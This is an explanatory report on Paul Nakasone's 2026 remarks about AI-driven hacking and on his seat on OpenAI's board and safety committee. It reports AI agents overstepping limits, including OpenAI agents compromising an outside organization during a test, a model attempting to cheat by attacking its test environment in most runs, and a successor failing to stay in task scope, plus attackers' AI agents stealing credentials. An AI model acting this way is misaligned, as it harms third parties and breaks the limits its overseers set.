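Nakasone argued at a security conference on October 6, 2026, that AI had sharply reduced the time defenders have to stop an intruder. He said hackers needed hours to spread through a network when he took command in 2018, but an average of 29 minutes by 2025. The 29-minute figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike and measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. Otto, who reported the speech, calls it dwell time, which usually means how long an intruder stays in a network before being discovered.

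Nakasone compared it with an "old mantra" for defenders, the 1-10-60 rule, which allows one minute to notice an intrusion, 10 to decide what to do and 60 to do it. If the steps run one after another, the defender finishes after 71 minutes, 42 minutes too late to contain the average intruder. If the numbers are deadlines counted from the start of the intrusion, the defender is still 31 minutes late.

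The first two steps still fit within the intruders' average of 29 minutes. A team that follows the rule has decided what to do after 10 or 11 minutes, leaving 18 or 19 to isolate machines and cancel passwords. That is about a third of the time the rule allows for the response. Software can act this quickly if people have approved the actions in advance, so the limits on automated defense matter a great deal. Even software may be too slow, because many intruders are faster than average.

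When a defender misses the deadline, the intruder has reached a second machine and there is more to clean up, but the intruder may not yet have stolen anything. The average covers both intruders who used AI and those who did not, so it does not show how much AI has contributed.

More recent attacks support Nakasone's point better than the average does. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an AI agent inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organization. The agent switched tactics 29 seconds after the network's defenses blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the server that controls logins. A team that began following the old rule when the first attempt was blocked would have had about six minutes to act after making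 its decision. CrowdStrike, which reported the case, is moving away from breakout time as a measure.

### The defender's window

Nakasone still thought defenders had a temporary advantage, which he called a "defender's window". He said adversaries "haven't caught up" and had not yet used AI's full capacity against critical infrastructure and the most sensitive organizations.

The phrase "defenders' window" was in use before Nakasone's speech. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that OpenAI, where Nakasone is a board member, and more than 100 other companies and organizations published an open letter about it on August 27, 2026. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. Many signatories sell AI or security products, so they stand to gain if organizations follow the letter's advice. Two weeks after the speech, OpenAI's *Democratic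 governance of frontier AI, part II* defined the window as a limited opportunity to give defenders advanced AI before powerful hacking tools become widely available.

The strongest part of the argument is its premise that AI helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. NATO defenders already use AI to look for flaws in their own systems, according to *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026).

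Defenders must also be able to fix what they find, and the argument is much weaker on this point. A software company has to write a patch, and then every customer has to install it. The Record reported that Microsoft disclosed nearly 1,000 bugs in its September 2026 monthly update and that attackers were already exploiting two of them. A small hospital or water company may not have the staff to deal with so many. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, then target anyone who has not installed it. Faster discovery can therefore increase the danger for organizations that patch slowly.

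The letter's signatories listed unpatched software and aging systems among the main weaknesses and called for money and hands-on help for critical infrastructure. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly recommends that the government help companies decide which flaws to fix first, and that every business using software strengthen its defenses within months.

The premise that adversaries have not caught up is harder to judge. Konkel and DiMolfetta report that intruders used AI in recent break-ins at American and Canadian systems. The Argentine attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organizations and was one of four attackers CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026, all of whom used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. CrowdStrike could observe the agents because the attackers had left their files exposed online, so more careful attackers could easily have escaped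 notice.

These cases do not refute Nakasone's narrower claim that adversaries have yet to use AI's full capacity against the most important targets, since CrowdStrike described the four campaigns as "baseline" operations. But Nakasone had sounded less confident in May, when he told a conference, "Our adversaries are ahead of where we're at today" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone*). He also warned that adversaries were probably already inside his listeners' networks, so he may have meant their access rather than their AI. Other experts disagree with him more directly. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that officials and industry leaders at a 2026 Vanderbilt University summit expected attackers to benefit first. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not fixed.

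Finally, the window has to last long enough to be useful. Soon after the June 2026 executive order on AI testing, ThreatBeat's *Closing the frontier AI gap* estimated that defenders had three to five months before foreign adversaries could use comparable capabilities at scale. By that estimate, the window would have closed between September and November, around the time of Nakasone's speech, though he gave no closing date himself.

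Developers cannot recall open-weight models after releasing them, so defenders' head start is hard to extend. Once a downloadable model is good enough for serious attacks, restricting the best models no longer keeps that ability from attackers. An electricity company that needs two years to replace an old control system would gain little from a five-month head start.

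## Nakasone at OpenAI: what a board member can oversee

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024, four months after he left the NSA. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which was then two weeks old and could only give advice. The committee can now stop OpenAI from releasing a model. But it meets in private, so outsiders know much more about its powers than about what Nakasone has done with them.

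### Why OpenAI wanted him

In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as mainly about cybersecurity. The company wanted to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data. It also expected Nakasone to help it understand how AI could more quickly detect attacks on hospitals, schools and financial institutions.

This was a sensible reason to appoint him. Nakasone had spent almost six years receiving secret intelligence about the foreign spies most likely to steal a leading model. Few other candidates could have told the board whether the company's defenses would hold against a state rather than a criminal gang. OpenAI already had some of this expertise from Rob Joyce, an adviser who had run cybersecurity at the NSA under Nakasone. But unlike an adviser, a director can vote to replace managers who ignore the board.

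The appointment of Nakasone, a specialist in AI security, came at an awkward time because OpenAI had lost two leading specialists in AI safety in May. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike had together led its research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded their team, and an Associated Press story in Fortune, *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024), described the new committee as its replacement.

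### Snowden and the other critics

The next day, Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013, called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). He wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board, but did not say what it was.

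Snowden offered no evidence that the NSA would gain access to people's conversations with ChatGPT. Section 702 already lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, whoever sits on their boards. A milder version of his complaint is more plausible, that a director who spent his career working for the government may lean toward quietly complying with its demands rather than fighting them.

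As director, Nakasone defended the NSA's powers. In January 2023 he urged Congress to renew Section 702, which critics wanted to restrict because it also collects Americans' messages to foreigners. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that December, he confirmed that the NSA bought some records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers without a warrant. He defended the purchases as useful for cybersecurity. Such records show which computers connected to each other, not what people wrote. Any serving director would probably have said the same, but Nakasone continued to ask for trust in the agency after he retired.

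Other doubts concern his expertise. Nakasone knows how to protect a model's weights from theft, but a career in intelligence does not teach someone to judge whether a chatbot will harm a lonely teenager or whether an AI agent will stick to its task. One reply is that a committee needs members with different expertise. Zico Kolter, who became its chair in September 2024, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter listed stolen weights, agents that leak data after reading malicious text, bioweapons and users' mental health among the committee's concerns. Nakasone is well qualified to judge the first two.

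That is a good defense of having Nakasone on the committee, but a weaker defense of the committee as a whole. Kolter was the only AI researcher among its four members. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony. The other three had to rely heavily on Kolter and on OpenAI's own staff for hard technical questions about a model's behavior.

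### How the committee gained its powers

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board. D'Angelo, Seligman, board chair Bret Taylor and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led it, and five senior OpenAI employees were also members. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices, so Altman was helping to lead a review of his own company.

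The committee recommended, among other things, that it become independent, and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on September 16, named only Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, so Altman was no longer on the committee. The committee could now, "along with the full board", delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It had also reviewed the safety tests of o1, then OpenAI's newest model.

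Several other recommendations were close to Nakasone's field. OpenAI said it would hire more people for round-the-clock security, restrict the flow of sensitive information inside the company, and consider a center where AI companies could share intelligence about threats. OpenAI did not say which member had proposed each recommendation.

The third change came in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. In return it made commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a signed memorandum.

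Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, which cover only the dangers that OpenAI's staff thought to measure. Its chair cannot sit on the for-profit board but can attend all its meetings. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware secured similar promises, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

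Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but OpenAI now owed those commitments to someone outside the company. California can take a dispute to court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. The Foundation must tell California before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require it to get the state's permission.

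### Three members on both boards

As of November 2025, three of the committee's four members also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that every Foundation director except Kolter would serve on both boards, so Nakasone was one of the three. These three therefore help run a business that earns money by releasing models, and also decide whether a release is safe.

OpenAI says its boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards hear about products early and can raise concerns before the company has spent heavily on a launch. California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but training doesn't remove the conflict. If Nakasone votes as a committee member to delay a model, he may later have to deal with the lost revenue as a director of the company.

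Separate boards would not remove all the financial pressure either. The Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group at the time of the reorganization, a stake worth about $130 billion, so its charitable work depends on the company's success. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). If the sale goes ahead, any delay could affect the share price. LAist reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

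Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Staff are important because the committee's members have other jobs. Nakasone was also directing a national security institute at Vanderbilt University, where he was a research professor and an adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). OpenAI's managers brief the committee on safety tests, and without its own staff, it has to rely largely on what the company reports to judge the company's work.

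### The Astra releases

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused some internal work. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, which none of its earlier models had done. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

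OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified two main dangers: criminals or spies could misuse the model, or the model could attack something on its own. Nakasone's experience applies mainly to misuse. The second danger had already occurred during a hacking test, when OpenAI's agents compromised an outside organization's systems. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to improve its controls.

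OpenAI argued that Astra was safe enough to release. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the incident and gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, which used prompts meant to trick a model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. OpenAI's other safeguards would still have to stop the attempts Astra didn't refuse, roughly one in 12.

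OpenAI released Astra in early September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says the committee has the final say on such releases. It therefore either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. *Path to Astra* does not mention the committee, and Kolter had said nothing publicly about the recent safety incidents. At launch OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but it did not say whether the committee had asked for this.

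Later that month OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the agent had failed to stay within the scope of its tasks. Either the committee or OpenAI's managers could have decided on the delay.

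### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, between the release of Astra and the decision to withhold its successor. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, until 2021 and later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. His appointment gave the committee a second AI researcher and much more of the expertise that Nakasone lacks.

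In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year, and a 15% chance over three years. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took these issues. That remark is the nearest thing to a public assessment of Nakasone's work on the committee, but it comes from a new colleague and does not single him out.

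The OpenAI Foundation said Christiano would be only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. In June 2026, Inside Philanthropy still listed Nakasone as a member of the Foundation's board and the committee. If he, D'Angelo and Seligman have all kept their seats, three of the committee's five members still sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

Christiano's arrival may not fulfill a promise OpenAI made in 2025. Delaware asked that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the for-profit board, and Kolter and Christiano make two. Under California's memorandum, however, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" would serve only on the Foundation's board, in addition to Kolter. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so on a strict reading, one of the directors serving then had to give up a seat on the for-profit board by late October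 2026.

Nakasone was on the committee when it recommended its own independence and reviewed o1. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Nakasone helped delay or approve any model.

### Nakasone defends Anthropic

Nakasone's own views were much clearer in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without a ban on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier from military work on security grounds. He also said military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks shortly afterward.

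Three days later Nakasone told an Aspen Institute conference that Anthropic was "not a supply chain risk", according to Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk:" Ex-NSA, OpenAI board member*. He said the government needed all the large American AI companies as partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that labeling one of them a risk could undo the Pentagon's decades of work to build trust in Silicon Valley.

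Nakasone was well placed to judge the label because he led the NSA during the SolarWinds campaign and had dealt with a real attack through a supplier. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, supports Nakasone's view on legal grounds. Congress wrote the relevant laws with foreign adversaries in mind, and the Pentagon had never publicly used the most likely one against any company.

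However, his remarks did not put him in conflict with OpenAI. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman had already called the label "a very bad decision". OpenAI would gain customers if the government shut out a rival, but it also had reason to fear the same treatment in a future dispute.

Nakasone also addressed the fear that the military would use AI for mass surveillance. He said surveillance had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, and that lawmakers should think harder about how to monitor military AI. He said Americans instinctively regard government surveillance as bad and that the public needed to trust the NSA to follow "the letter of the law".

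This does not answer critics who think the law allows too much. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database points out that intelligence agencies can already record calls between Americans and people abroad and buy personal data in bulk. AI makes such data more revealing because it can combine the phone locations and app records of millions of people, far more than analysts could study by hand. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, took almost the opposite position from Nakasone's when he wrote, according to TechRadar, that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

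### What OpenAI's contract says about the NSA

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon originally allowed "all lawful purposes" and relied on much the same laws that Nakasone cited. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, admitted that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial data. She said the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

After more criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the new wording, which forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans in the United States. It also forbids deliberately tracking them with purchased data. Because the ban is limited to intentional surveillance, an analyst who targets a foreigner may still end up reading an American's messages.

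OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. The two new clauses that OpenAI published do not mention the NSA, so the public has only the company's description of this promise. OpenAI wrote that serving the NSA would require "a new agreement", but Altman called it "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). A modification sounds easier to arrange. According to the San Antonio Observer, Mulligan said OpenAI might consider working with the NSA in the future.

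OpenAI has some practical ways to enforce the limits. It runs the models in the cloud, controls their safety software and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. Duffy doubts this is much protection, because Anthropic had also assumed it could end its contract.

Using a model on a classified network is a form of deployment, so the Safety and Security Committee could reasonably have reviewed the deal. OpenAI's account does not say whether the committee did, and does not mention Nakasone.

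### Jobs after government

In December 2024 Nakasone joined the board of WitnessAI, which sells software that monitors and controls how a company's employees use AI. It was his second AI board that year, according to AllSides' *Former NSA chief joins board of second AI company in one year*. Haugh went into investment with Ballistic Ventures, which funds young cybersecurity companies, and Insight Partners, a larger software investor. Unlike investment firms, which want companies to grow, Nakasone's committee is supposed to slow OpenAI down when necessary.

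In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, to advise on how AI can strengthen national security, working with governments and allied institutions. He works with the company's leaders, while Nakasone is supposed to oversee them.

Federal law allows moves like these but limits lobbying afterward. Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code permanently bars former officials from representing others before the government on specific matters, such as contracts, that they personally worked on. It also bars senior officers from lobbying their old department for a year. The 2018 defense authorization act bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years. Neither law stops a retired general from joining a company's board or advising the company on its own security.

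Nakasone left office in early February 2024, so his two-year ban had probably expired a few weeks before OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal. Haugh's lasts until at least April 2027. Hartman, a three-star general, faces the same two-year ban after he retires.
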